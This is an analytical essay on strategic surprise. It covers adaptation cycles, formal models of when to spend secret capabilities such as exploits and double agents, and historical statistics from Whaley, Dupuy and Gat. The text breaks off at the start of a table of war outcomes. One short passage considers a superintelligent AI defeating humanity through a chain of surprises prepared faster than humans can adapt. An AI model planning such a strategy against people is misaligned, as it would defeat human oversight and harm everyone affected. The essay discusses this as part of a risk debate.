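# Strategic surprise as a wasting asset: does it work only once?

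## What strategic surprise is and what it means to use it up

A strategic surprise is an attack, weapon or method that the victim's leaders did not expect and that changes the course of a war or rivalry. The standard example is the Japanese raid on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 are another. Surprise can let attackers achieve things that would be impossible against a prepared opponent. It is used up once the victim works out what happened and finds a counter, because the same move then no longer works.

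Soldiers distinguish tactical, operational and strategic surprise. Smith (2011), in *Improvised Explosive Devices in Iraq, 2003-09*, sorts them by the response they force rather than the size of the attack. A surprise is tactical if the commander on the spot can deal with it using the means at hand. It is operational if the response requires more, such as moving forces around the theatre or releasing reserves, and strategic if it requires the nation's own resources. By this measure, even a small, old weapon can cause strategic surprise. Roadside bombs in Iraq killed a few soldiers at a time, yet in October 2003 General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, asked Washington for a "Manhattan-like project" against them.

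*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, also includes the response in its definition, and adds that the surprised party must be a policymaker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, it shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not build competitive AI at scale, but most AI researchers were not shocked. Under this definition, whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how strongly the victim's government chooses to respond, an awkward consequence that the paper accepts.

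Victims of strategic surprise rarely get everything wrong. Cancian (2018), in *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting*, points out that the United States expected a war with Japan in 1941 but was wrong about where it would start. The Soviet Union expected Germany to attack eventually but was wrong about when. In Korea in 1950, American commanders could see that China was able to intervene, but not why it would want to. A victim can also be wrong about whether an attack is coming, about the method (France in 1940 had more and better tanks than Germany, which used its own differently), or about the weapon. Partial surprise is often enough. According to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), the enemy need only become "aware too late to react effectively".

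Langan Riekhof and Lin group the traditional cases into surprise attacks, new capabilities, new uses of existing weapons, and behaviour that breaks a rival's pattern. For technology they propose six categories, which follow an invention through its life:

- A revolutionary discovery emerges. Cold fusion would have been one, had it worked.
- An expected invention arrives at an unexpected time, as the Soviet atomic bomb did in August 1949, at least five years ahead of the intelligence estimates.
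- People find an unintended use for something, such as dropping grenades from hobby drones.
- A technology spreads faster or further than anyone planned for, as smartphones did.
- Side effects appear much later. Asbestos is their example of a useful product that turned out to cause cancer.
- Several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and phones.

Many of these surprises, such as the harm from asbestos, have no attacker. Surprise can be used up only where somebody holds an advantage and chooses when to reveal it, which fits new weapons and new uses of old ones much better than side effects.

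### How surprise produces its effect

Wirtz argues in *Theory of Surprise* that surprise is powerful because it temporarily removes the enemy's resistance. Wirtz quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote that without a reacting enemy war "becomes mere administration". An attacker who has achieved surprise can calculate when a column will reach a town from how fast the trucks drive, because the enemy has not blown up the bridges, blocked the road or aimed guns at it.

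The weaker side has the most to gain from surprise, since it could never reach the same objective against an alert opponent. For the same reason, the opponent finds it hard to take the plan seriously beforehand. Wirtz borrows this point from Michael Handel, a scholar of intelligence at the U.S. Naval War College, who argued that the riskier an operation looks, the more readily the victim dismisses warnings of it, which makes the operation less risky.

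Wirtz applied the argument to the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 in Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. Officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's means, which would have been true against an alert army. But the units on the Gaza border were at half strength because of a religious holiday and the Sabbath, and about 4,000 raiders came through in some 30 places. They hoped to reach the West Bank, but the raid petered out about halfway there. The long war that followed depended on the balance of strength, which Hamas had needed surprise to get around.

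A defender can also be alert and in the right place but equipped for a different kind of war. American forces in Iraq had few armoured transport vehicles when the bombing campaign against them began, because they had not prepared for that kind of war. Whatever the fault, the attacker has an advantage until the defender corrects it.

The exception is a surprise so large that the war ends before the enemy can adapt. Cancian counts nuclear weapons in 1945 as the only technological surprise to have been decisive in this way. Poison gas in the First World War was more typical. The Germans had not prepared to exploit the advantage it gave them, and their enemies developed countermeasures before they could.

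### The four steps of adaptation

Smith describes a cycle that starts when a surprise puts a force at a disadvantage and ends when the force has recovered its former position. Dividing the victim's work into four steps helps to compare recoveries across very different wars. The victim has to notice that something new is happening, diagnose it, devise a counter, and spread the counter to everyone who needs it. The adaptation time is the time from the first use of a surprise until the counter is in general use.

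Defenders usually notice a surprise quickly when it causes casualties. In Iraq, the first American death from a roadside bomb after the invasion phase came on 28 June 2003. In August and September such bombs killed more Americans than small arms, rocket-propelled grenades and indirect fire combined, and Abizaid's request followed in October. An attacker who wants to delay detection has to hide the damage. Axelrod's *Estimating the best time to launch a cyber attack* describes sabotage software that fed a control room readings of a constant, correct speed while it interfered with the centrifuges.

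Diagnosis can take far longer, often because of the victim's own pride. In the Second World War, American submariners fired torpedoes that ran too deep or failed to explode. Cancian recounts that the navy took years to acknowledge and fix the defects, because senior officers blamed the crews' shooting and the engineers denied that their new design could be at fault. The enemy had done nothing clever, so this is a fairly pure case of an organisation blocking its own diagnosis. The Israeli brigadier-general Meir Finkel, who ran his army's centre for strategic learning from 2014 to 2019, describes a procedure meant to prevent this, in which commanders assume that their own concept is inadequate before they study the enemy. He admits that this is uncomfortable, since they must keep persuading their subordinates that the current plans are sound.

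Devising a counter may take years of research, or almost none. To counter German submarines, the Allies needed convoys, air patrols, better sonar and radar, a homing torpedo and more shipyards. But much of the answer to roadside bombs already existed. South African engineers had perfected the V-shaped hull, which deflects a blast away from the crew, more than 20 years earlier, and British forces had used electronic jamming against bombs in Northern Ireland for almost as long.

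The Americans still took years to spread it. According to Smith's chronology, troops in the field asked for 1,169 better-protected vehicles in June 2005, and the programme to supply them started in November 2006. It sped up after Robert Gates, the new defence secretary, made it the Pentagon's highest purchasing priority. By January 2010 the military had delivered 15,000 vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan, out of orders for more than 25,000, at a cost of over $22 billion. Finkel's army, by contrast, runs a wartime centre that collects reports from the front and sends solutions back to the units within 24 hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since sending units new tactics is faster than building them new vehicles. But it suggests that adaptation time depends heavily on the kind of counter needed and on whether someone senior is pushing for it.

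### Surprise as a wasting asset

A wasting asset loses value through use or over time. The term comes from accounting, where a mine is a typical example because each ton of ore sold leaves less in the ground. In war, the asset is a surprise resource, meaning whatever makes a surprise possible. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) lists double agents, spies, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedure. The holder can usually exploit these only by risking their exposure. An army that acts on a decoded message may prompt the enemy to change the code, and the army then loses its source after one success.

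A resource can also lose its value while the holder waits to use it. The enemy may change the code as a matter of routine, catch the spy, or happen to build a weapon that makes the secret one obsolete. If the resource is a flaw in software, the maker may find and fix it. Axelrod's later work on cyber conflict calls a resource's chance of surviving use its stealth, and its chance of surviving disuse its persistence. The holder has to weigh the risk of exposing the resource now against the risk of losing it before a more important day comes.

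### Three claims in "it works only once"

People who say surprise works only once may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that a trick fails when repeated against the same victim. On 11 September 2001, one such trick stopped working in less than a morning. The hijackers had relied on passengers not knowing that they were in a fight. Passengers on the fourth aircraft went through all four steps of adaptation during the flight. They learned from phone calls what was probably going to happen to them, and they stopped the hijackers from completing the mission.

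A broader claim is that a type of weapon or method loses its edge even when the attacker varies the details or picks a new target. Japan's Zero fighter fits this claim, since Cancian credits it with about a year of dominance in the air, until the Allies had better tactics and aircraft. The roadside bomb fits badly. American deaths from it in Iraq did fall back to their mid-2003 level by mid-2008, but Smith warns that the fading of the insurgency as a whole may account for part of the drop. For Afghanistan, *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) used newly declassified military records of individual explosions from 2006 to 2014 and found that neither detonation rates nor casualty rates declined, despite heavy American spending on protection. It attributes this to the insurgents adapting too. *How the IED Won*, written by a bomb-disposal officer for War on the Rocks, similarly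 concludes that the counters improved a soldier's odds in any single encounter, but the bombs got cheaper and their builders kept the initiative.

By 2014, no American soldier was surprised to meet a roadside bomb, but the weapon had kept much of its usefulness. A weapon can keep causing casualties after its victims have come to expect it, so a count of casualties can overstate how long a surprise lasts.

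The broadest claim is that surprise of any kind becomes harder to achieve, because victims grow wary and have better means of watching. The early signs are against this. CIA's *Strategic Warning* observes that nearly all nations have shown they can achieve tactical surprise, except in unusual circumstances. Cancian thinks some surprise is inevitable, and the research project behind his article changed its name from "avoiding surprise" to "coping with surprise". Langan Riekhof and Lin expect technology to make surprises more frequent. The U.S. Army's manual, however, notes that modern surveillance and social media make large troop movements difficult to conceal. That is surely right about troops, but Axelrod argued in 1979 that better observation may increase the potential for surprise and deception. Hamas's preparations show one way this can happen. Its members discussed the coming raid only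 through couriers and secure lines. On lines they knew Israel had compromised, they spoke openly of a decision not to resume fighting, and Israel, which Egypt and Syria had caught unprepared in 1973, was listening to those conversations.

If only the narrow claim is true, an attacker with many different tricks can keep winning, but if the broad claim is true, even an inventive attacker will eventually run out of tricks that work.

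The same issue comes up in debates on AI risk. Some people argue that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could defeat humanity by out-planning it. Humans who adapted would blunt each plan in turn, unless the AI could prepare its next surprise faster than they could recover from the last.

The evidence on strategic surprise is very uneven. Formal models can show when a rational holder should use a surprise resource and what the answer depends on, but not how real leaders behave. Statistics on past attacks can show how often the side that struck by surprise went on to win its war, but weak and desperate states are drawn to surprise, which makes any comparison harder to interpret. Case histories from the Second World War and from 1973 show in more detail which step of adaptation delayed the victim. Records of deception bear most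 directly on whether a trick can work twice on the same victim. Evidence on actual rates of decay comes from the war in Ukraine, where both sides counter each other's new weapons, and from software, where researchers have measured how long secret flaws stay secret. Nobody has such evidence about a superintelligent planner, so arguments about one have to rely on the human record and on a judgement about which parts of it would still apply.

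## Formal models of when to spend a surprise

Axelrod treated the decision to use codes, double agents and new weapons, different as they are, as a single problem. A double agent can earn trust through years of true reports, deceive the enemy once about something important, and probably never work again. The enemy can begin studying a new weapon the first day it is used. In each case the holder knows the current stakes, has only a rough idea of future ones, and must decide whether to use the asset now or wait. Some of the paper's most useful conclusions come from considering how real leaders would depart from the model's recommendations.

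### The die-rolling game

Axelrod turned the choice into a game. Each roll of a die gives the stakes of one event, and after each roll the player either uses the resource or pays to wait for a better number. A player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average. The average rises to $7.80 for a player who waits for at least a two and $8.25 for at least a three, then falls to $8 for at least a four and $6 for at least a five. A player who waits for a six loses $3 on average.

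All six figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 on average and the single use of the resource pays three times the number on the die. A six then pays $18, but getting one takes six rolls on average, which cost $21. Because these figures are averages, they don't account for any dislike of risk. They also apply only if the player can afford to keep rolling until a good number comes up, and a state that is losing a war may not be able to wait that long.

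Axelrod proved that the best policy in this kind of game is a threshold rule, under which the player uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a set level and otherwise waits.

### The value of a resource

In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to attacks on computers. They allowed a resource to survive being used, and they allowed it to decay while its holder waits. Their model has these parts:

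- The stakes, s, are what the holder can gain today. The holder knows today's stakes and how often each level comes up, but not when.
- Stealth, S, and persistence, P, are the resource's chances of still working next period: S if the holder uses it now, P if not.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain next year is worth today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the holder uses the resource.
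- G(T) is the average gain on the occasions when the holder does use it. With a fair die and a threshold of 5, it is the average of 5 and 6, or 5.5.

The value of the resource, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first half covers the years when the stakes reach the threshold. The holder collects the gain and keeps whatever chance remains of using the resource again. The second half covers the years when the holder waits and hopes that it survives. V appears on both sides because a resource that survives until next year will be worth as much then as it is now. Collecting the terms in V gives

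V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Suppose that stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely, that w is 0.9, that persistence is 0.8, and that using the resource halves its chance of survival, so that stealth is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, four of the six faces qualify, so the chance of use is 2/3, and the average gain is 4.5. The top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.72) + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4, which is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. Dividing gives 5.77. The other thresholds work the same way:

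| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.94 |

A threshold of 3 is best, but only by a small margin. In this example, waiting too long is much worse than acting too soon. A holder who uses the resource at every opportunity loses about 5% of its value, while one who waits for a six loses almost half.

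The equation also shows why a single threshold is enough. Using the resource today yields s now and wSV later, while waiting yields wPV, so the holder should use it whenever s is greater than w(P − S)V. This threshold is the expected future value that the holder gives up by acting, and it does not depend on today's stakes. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so the holder should wait on a roll of 2 and act on a roll of 3 or more.

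### What makes waiting pay

Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold for resources of increasing persistence, with stealth set at half of persistence. Up to a persistence of 0.4, the best policy was to use the resource on any roll, since there is little reason to save a resource that will probably not work next year. The best threshold was 2 at a persistence of 0.6 and 0.7, 3 at 0.8 and 0.9, and 4 for a resource that never decays unused. Because stealth also rises in these figures, and higher stealth lowers the threshold, the effect of persistence alone is somewhat stronger than they suggest.

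Greater stealth favors using a resource more often, whereas greater persistence favors waiting, though both make the resource more valuable. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when stealth is 0.4 or less, falls to 2 at 0.5, and reaches 1 at 0.7. Once stealth equals persistence, using the resource adds no risk, so the holder should use it every time.

The third influence is how unequal the stakes are. Thieves who sell stolen card numbers earn about the same each day, so they should use a flaw at once and for as long as it works. In international affairs, Axelrod and Iliev argue, the biggest events matter far more than typical ones. They represent this with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same w, P and S as before, the best threshold is the fourth face, worth 8, rather than the third face as on the ordinary die. The resource is then worth 20.3,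 compared with 20.0 if the holder waits for a 16. A holder who expects a few enormous events can therefore let many ordinary ones pass.

Axelrod and Iliev's example of a state that failed to wait is China in 2010. Japan had detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China abruptly stopped shipping rare earths, metals that electronics and car makers need. It controlled 97% of the world's exports of them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and plants outside China. Axelrod and Iliev classify the embargo as a resource with high persistence, because other countries had been willing to close their own mines, and very low stealth. They conclude that China should have saved it for a dispute with higher stakes.

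Axelrod and Iliev also wrote that China had lost the ability to coerce in this way again, which was too strong. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, and factories abroad ran short again. Importers had known of the danger for 15 years but had not built enough capacity. The stealth of a resource depends on what the victim does after noticing its use, and Axelrod and Iliev assumed an energetic response when they rated stealth low.

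### Stakes that change over time

Unlike rolls of a die, the stakes in a real crisis are related from one day to the next. If today's stakes are high because two states are close to war, tomorrow's will probably be high too, and perhaps higher. The holder of a surprise might therefore sensibly wait at stakes of 5 in an escalating crisis, expecting a 6 within days, but act at stakes of 4 in a quiet decade. Axelrod noted in 1979 that in a broader class of models, where the present state affects the next one, the best rule need not be a threshold.

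Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, make this one of several complaints. They also think that "stakes" is too vague to be of use, because in a polarised government every situation counts as high stakes. And they object that the equation has no term for losses, such as the damage to American relations with Germany after the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone came out. (Axelrod and Iliev do say that G should include political costs, but their worked figures leave them out.)

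Paulson and Griffin drop the stakes and ask directly for the best date, τ, to deploy a weapon. The weapon must first survive unused until that date. From then on it brings a gain, G, in each period that it stays hidden and a loss, L, in each period after its discovery:

V(τ) = (wP)^τ × G(τ) + the sum, over every later period t, of w^t × [S^(t−τ) × G(t) + (1 − S^(t−τ)) × L(t)]

They prove that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the best time to use the weapon is either now or never. The formula contains a slip, since the later gains and losses should also depend on the weapon having survived until τ. With constant gains and losses, correcting it makes the result almost obvious, because each period of delay multiplies the whole value by wP, which is less than one. Delay therefore reduces the value of a weapon worth using and cannot make any other weapon worth using.

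This fits what Axelrod and Iliev found for constant stakes and adds that some weapons are not worth using at all. It also shows that waiting is worthwhile only if a better opportunity may come later.

In a second version, Paulson and Griffin let the gain drift randomly up or down and simulated 10,000 runs of ten steps. The best date was typically the last step when the swings were small, and usually around the first when the swings were ten times larger. They conclude that volatile gains favour early use. That conclusion is weak because they picked the best date for each run after seeing the whole run, which no planner can do. Their own results also include a case where larger swings made early use less attractive. With figures meant to represent Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, immediate use went from always being best to being best about 35% of the time.

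### An opponent who reacts

Holding a surprise back can itself change the stakes, which is a bigger problem for the die game. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev builds a model around China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950. China wanted to stop American-led forces from unifying Korea, and an open mobilisation might have deterred them. Instead, it secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea, hiding by day and marching over mountain roads. The American command believed it faced no more than about 70,000, and on 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive he expected to end the war.

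In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand. If the other rejects it, war follows, but the side that rejected it can first buy extra arms. It does so only if it thinks its opponent is likely enough to be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra arms cost a tenth of what is in dispute and cut a strong opponent's chance of winning by 25 percentage points but a weak one's by only 5. Arming is then worthwhile if the probability that the opponent is strong exceeds one in four. A strong state therefore has a reason to demand no more than a weak one would, to keep that probability down. If the other side accepts, the strong state has settled for a poor bargain, but if it refuses, the strong state fights an unprepared enemy. Slantchev shows that strong states will sometimes do this.

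By hiding its army, China gave up its best chance of preventing the American advance. It therefore helped create the battle in which its surprise succeeded, rather than waiting for one to arise by chance. A model that treats the stakes as independent of whether the holder keeps the surprise hidden leaves out this drawback of secrecy.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, look at the same dilemma in peacetime. A weapon can deter only enemies who know about it, but once they know, it may stop working. Green and Long advise governments to consider how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because the Soviets could build quieter boats. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the Americans needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983,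 after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, Washington published its intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. Other sources could replace the intercepts, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, a longer study of Cold War anti-submarine warfare, Green and Long (2019) find the same two considerations at work.

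Both considerations fit into the Axelrod–Iliev equation. Stealth is higher when the adversary responds slowly. A capability with substitutes is worth less on its own, so its holder loses less by exposing it.

A middle course is to reveal what a weapon can do but hide how it does it. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter them. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* adds that a well-chosen revelation can lead a rival to waste money on the wrong weapons. Axelrod had noted a related reason to spend a resource in peacetime. If it decays at a steady yearly rate and important events are years apart, it will lose much of its value before the next one, so the holder may do better to use it now to influence what the other side builds.

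Keeping a weapon secret can also make it less effective. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that forces that never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions may find that it underperforms or does nothing at all. Green and Long report that some capabilities enter even classified American war games as what one organiser called "magic pixie dust", which players must trust to work. Persistence in the Axelrod–Iliev model covers only the chance that the enemy's defences stay open. The model assumes that the holder will still be able to use the weapon effectively after keeping it secret for ten years.

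The model also has only one active side, and Axelrod and Iliev asked for a version with two. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) had already modeled two active sides. It examined how each side's fear of a surprise attack can increase the other's, until two rational players are both more likely to strike than either would have been alone. In such a situation, a holder may use a surprise at low stakes only because it expects to lose the chance.

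*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates network security with a defender that chooses its precautions against an attacker. Both know the range of possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which unpublished ones it holds. Precautions reduce the work the defender can get done, because a machine that is offline for cleaning cannot do its job. The defender may therefore reasonably decide to stay somewhat vulnerable, whereas Axelrod and Iliev fold the victim's vigilance into the fixed numbers S and P.

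### Why an opponent looks most predictable before a surprise

Axelrod's warning about leaders follows from the threshold rule. A rival that saves its deceptions for major events behaves honestly the rest of the time. Observers who study it through years of minor events will see their predictions come true, so they will trust those predictions most when a major event arrives, which is when the rival has reason to break the pattern.

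Suppose a state deceives its rivals only in the most important 5% of events. An analyst who has followed it through 50 routine events has seen no deception and might put the risk next time at 1 or 2%. That is too high if the next event is routine, but if it is a major one, the true risk is close to 100%. Watching more routine events makes the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate, which may be part of why Axelrod thought better means of observation could increase the potential for surprise.

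Axelrod and Iliev argue that a quiet period in computer security may mean only that attackers are saving their best exploits for a crisis. Slantchev's model strengthens this point, because in it a strong opponent may show no sign of strength even during a crisis.

It is hard to say what an observer should do about this. The sociologist Erving Goffman wrote that nothing deserves trust when the stakes are high enough, but Axelrod replied that even then one has to trust something. For treaties, the paper proposes dividing the bargain into stages of roughly equal importance, as staged troop withdrawals do, so that neither side has an especially important stage to save its surprise for.

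### From one surprise to a chain

None of these models describes an attacker who follows one surprise with a different one. Each new surprise protects the advantage won by the last, and the attacker keeps the initiative if it can prepare the next surprise before the victim adapts to the current one.

As an invented example, suppose the defender always needs six months to adapt to a surprise. An attacker with a new surprise every four months strikes again while it still has two months of advantage left. An attacker that needs nine months between surprises leaves the defender three months in each cycle to counterattack or prepare.

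A reserve can hide slow preparation for a long time. The slower attacker finishes a new surprise every nine months. If it starts with three ready and launches one every six months, it does not run out until month 42, but with only one ready at the start, it loses the initiative in month six. A defender in the third year of the longer war could easily conclude that the attacker's inventiveness had no limit. An attacker can also have several teams work in parallel. Four teams that each need two years to prepare a surprise can together finish one every six months if they stagger their starts.

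Speed is not enough if each surprise achieves less than the one before. Suppose the first brings a gain of g and each later one brings a fraction r of the previous gain. The total is g + gr + gr² + …, which equals g/(1 − r) for an endless chain with r below 1. With g = 10, the total is about 33 if r is 0.7 and 100 if r is 0.9.

At r = 0.7, the first five surprises bring about 28 of the possible 33, and the tenth adds only 0.4. If defeating the opponent takes a total of 50, this attacker can never win, no matter how many surprises it produces or how fast. At r = 0.9, the attacker reaches 50 with the seventh surprise. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as surprises are added.

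If "it works only once" is meant narrowly, r could therefore stay close to 1 for an inventive attacker, whereas r falls if the phrase is meant broadly. Using one resource repeatedly is a special case. When the threshold is 1, the Axelrod–Iliev equation reduces to G/(1 − wS), which is the same sum with r equal to wS. In the worked example wS is only 0.36, so an attacker would want a different surprise each time.

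If each surprise after the first has a four-in-five chance of working, and the first failure ends the chain, the expected total at r = 0.9 drops from 100 to about 36. A constant r is also a simplification. An early success might raise later gains by destroying the staff or factories that the victim needs to adapt, or lower them by bringing new allies into the war against the attacker.

### How one revelation affects the rest

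The chain formula treats surprises as separate, but using one can reduce the persistence of others. Persistence depends partly on how vigilant the target is, and an attack makes targets more vigilant. Axelrod and Iliev observe that Stuxnet's escape led operators of industrial equipment in many countries to take software sabotage seriously. Unused weapons against similar equipment presumably lost some persistence as a result.

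By their figures, a resource with a persistence of 0.9 and stealth of half that drops in value from 6.52 to 5.27 if a scare lowers its persistence to 0.7 and its stealth in proportion. A holder with nine such resources in reserve loses about 11 in total, nearly twice the highest stakes the die can show. Using a tenth resource could therefore be a bad mistake even if it looks worthwhile by the single-resource equation. This also limits Green and Long's advice about substitutes, which reduce the loss from a revelation only if they still work after the enemy responds.

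Once the scare has happened, the best threshold for the remaining resources falls from 3 to 2, so the holder should be more willing to spend them. Axelrod and Iliev expect a similar effect from the growing market in zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. As more people search, someone else becomes more likely to find a given flaw, so its holder should use it sooner. A burst of new attacks after a first surprise may therefore come from an attacker using up a stock that is losing value, even though it looks to the victim like a strong chain. An attacker that foresees this has a reason to save related resources and use them together on one major occasion. A long chain requires surprises that do not share a weakness. One careful review may remove ten flaws in the same program, but a spy, a broken code and a new weapon can each remain useful after the others are discovered.

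## Statistics on surprise attacks and how their wars ended

Rough counts of past attacks show that attempts at surprise succeed very often, but that the sides that achieved surprise went on to win their wars less often. The formal models leave both rates open.

### Whaley's 68 cases

In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) was the first to count how often surprise and deception occur together. He searched standard and official histories of 16 wars, from the First World War to the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. He listed every case he could find in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, campaign or major battle, 68 in all. He also collected 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations that involved neither surprise nor deception, but did not try to make either group complete.

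Whaley defined surprise by its effect on the victim and deception by the attacker's intention, so that either could occur without the other.

| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples | Comparison operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 49 | 25 | 0 |
| Surprise only | 11 | 19 | 0 |
| Deception only | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 53 |

The invasion of Czechoslovakia involved both surprise and deception, but it came too late for his tables. Adding it brings the strategic totals to 61 cases with surprise and 57 with deception.

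Across all the operations in the table, attackers achieved surprise in 74 of the 84 where they used deception (88%) and in 30 of the 83 where they did not (36%). The second figure is probably too high, because the table greatly underrepresents ordinary battles with neither deception nor surprise, listing only 53. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley recalls that about halfway through the research he made it a rule to look closely for deception, "even faint hints" of it, whenever a source reported surprise. If he searched less hard where no source reported surprise, he will have missed some deceptions that failed, which would make the 88% figure too high as well.

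He found at least some fairly specific warning in every case. Even good security hid only part of the truth, so these attackers depended on the victim misreading what leaked out. Postponements helped them, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm when the attack is delayed. About 44% of the operations with a known deadline started late. False alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise. In at least five of those 17, some of the warnings were correct when the source gave them. Several excellent spies lost credibility this way just before they sent the warning that mattered.

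### What surprise is worth in battle

Attackers who achieved surprise inflicted an average of 14.5 casualties for each one they suffered, compared with 1.7 for attackers who did not. A few mass surrenders inflate the 14.5 figure. Without the most extreme tenth of cases, the averages are 5.3 and 1.1. Deception seems to add to the effect, since the ratio was 6.3 for surprise with deception and 2.0 for surprise without it.

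Whaley also graded each surprise from one to five by counting how many of these five things the victim got wrong: the place, the time, the strength of the attack, whether the enemy intended to attack at all, and its style, meaning new weapons or tactics. The attacker was defeated in 35 of the 59 operations without surprise, but in only one of the 50 that scored three or more. Seventeen of those 50 went far better than the attacking general had expected.

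Larger armies do not explain the gap. In the operations after the First World War, attackers with surprise outnumbered their enemies by about 1.2 to 1 on average, and attackers without it by about 1.1 to 1. Yet only 4 of the 67 operations with surprise ended in defeat, compared with 20 of the 34 without it.

These contrasts are so large that some of the effect is surely real, but Whaley's method exaggerates it. He treated lopsided casualties, and results far from what the commanders expected, as clues to surprise or deception. He was therefore more likely to record a battle with lopsided losses as a surprise, which partly guaranteed the link he then found between the two. A collection this small also contains patterns that probably mean nothing. For example, attacks launched on a Friday achieved surprise 12 times out of 14 and attacks on a Sunday 12 times out of 25, a difference Whaley could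 not explain.

Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who built mathematical models of combat, tried to quantify the advantage of surprise. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016), his 1977 model multiplied a force's combat power by about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise. A simpler version from 1990 used 2.20 and 1.10. Dupuy compared the results of real engagements with his models' predictions and judged how much of the difference was due to surprise. He never tested the resulting multipliers against his data, so they could also include the effects of other factors his models left out, such as an unusually able commander.

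In Dupuy's models, the effect of surprise lasts three days and declines by a third each day. If the decline applies only to the part of the multiplier above 1, complete surprise makes 10,000 soldiers worth 22,000 on the first day, 18,000 on the second, 14,000 on the third and 10,000 again on the fourth. An attacker outnumbered three to one would be the weaker side even on the first day, unless only part of the enemy force was within reach.

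A later study by the same institute, done for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 2004, also found that surprise helps. It compared surprise with other advantages in information. Woodford reports in *Dupuy's Verities* that surprise gave a larger benefit than better knowledge of the battlefield, which was mainly useful for avoiding being surprised. He calls the results tentative. The size of the effect remains very uncertain. A reader's comment under his article quotes the writer Jim Storr, who rated surprise above a ten-to-one advantage in numbers.

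### Thirteen opening surprises out of thirteen

Dupuy's multiplier describes engagements, and most of Whaley's cases took place during wars that had already begun. In *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, 2024), Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, lists 13 twentieth-century wars that began with an attempted surprise. The attackers achieved surprise in all 13. He writes that surprises attempted later in a war have a mixed record.

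Gat argues that the usual psychological explanations, such as closed minds and groupthink, cannot account for this, because they vary from one government to another and the outcome never did. He gives more weight to explanations from Richard Betts and Ephraim Kam, two scholars of surprise attack, that apply to almost any victim. War is rare compared with peace, and no country can stay fully alert for years. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, compared the problem to two parrots, one that predicts war every day and one that predicts peace. After the parrot predicting peace has been right for thousands of days, hardly anyone will listen to the other.

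A hypothetical example shows how hard this makes the analyst's job. Suppose war breaks out on one day in 5,000, and a warning system always detects it but raises a false alarm on 1% of peaceful days. The system will produce about 50 false alarms for each correct one, so a government that hears an alarm should put the chance of war that day at about 2%.

Governments can also see an army gathering on their border and still misjudge its purpose. American satellites showed Iraq's build-up opposite Kuwait in 1990, but Washington and Kuwait thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to win a disputed oil field. In 1941, Stalin thought German troops might be on the Soviet border to apply pressure, or because Germany feared a Soviet attack. Other victims thought the preparations were an exercise or a show for the enemy's own public. These explanations are often correct, because most build-ups do not lead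 to war.

Gat's exception is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American intelligence publicly warned that an attack was coming and gave a date, which was two days early only because Russia postponed. Gat suspects the Americans had a source inside the Russian leadership. Despite the warning, the Ukrainian authorities believed that Russia was only making threats, as did nearly every Israeli expert Gat heard.

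### How the thirteen wars ended

Gat does not sort these wars by result. The table compares each attacker's main aim with what it eventually got.

| Attack | Main aim | Gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan on Russia, 1904 | Push Russia out of Korea and southern Manchuria | Yes |
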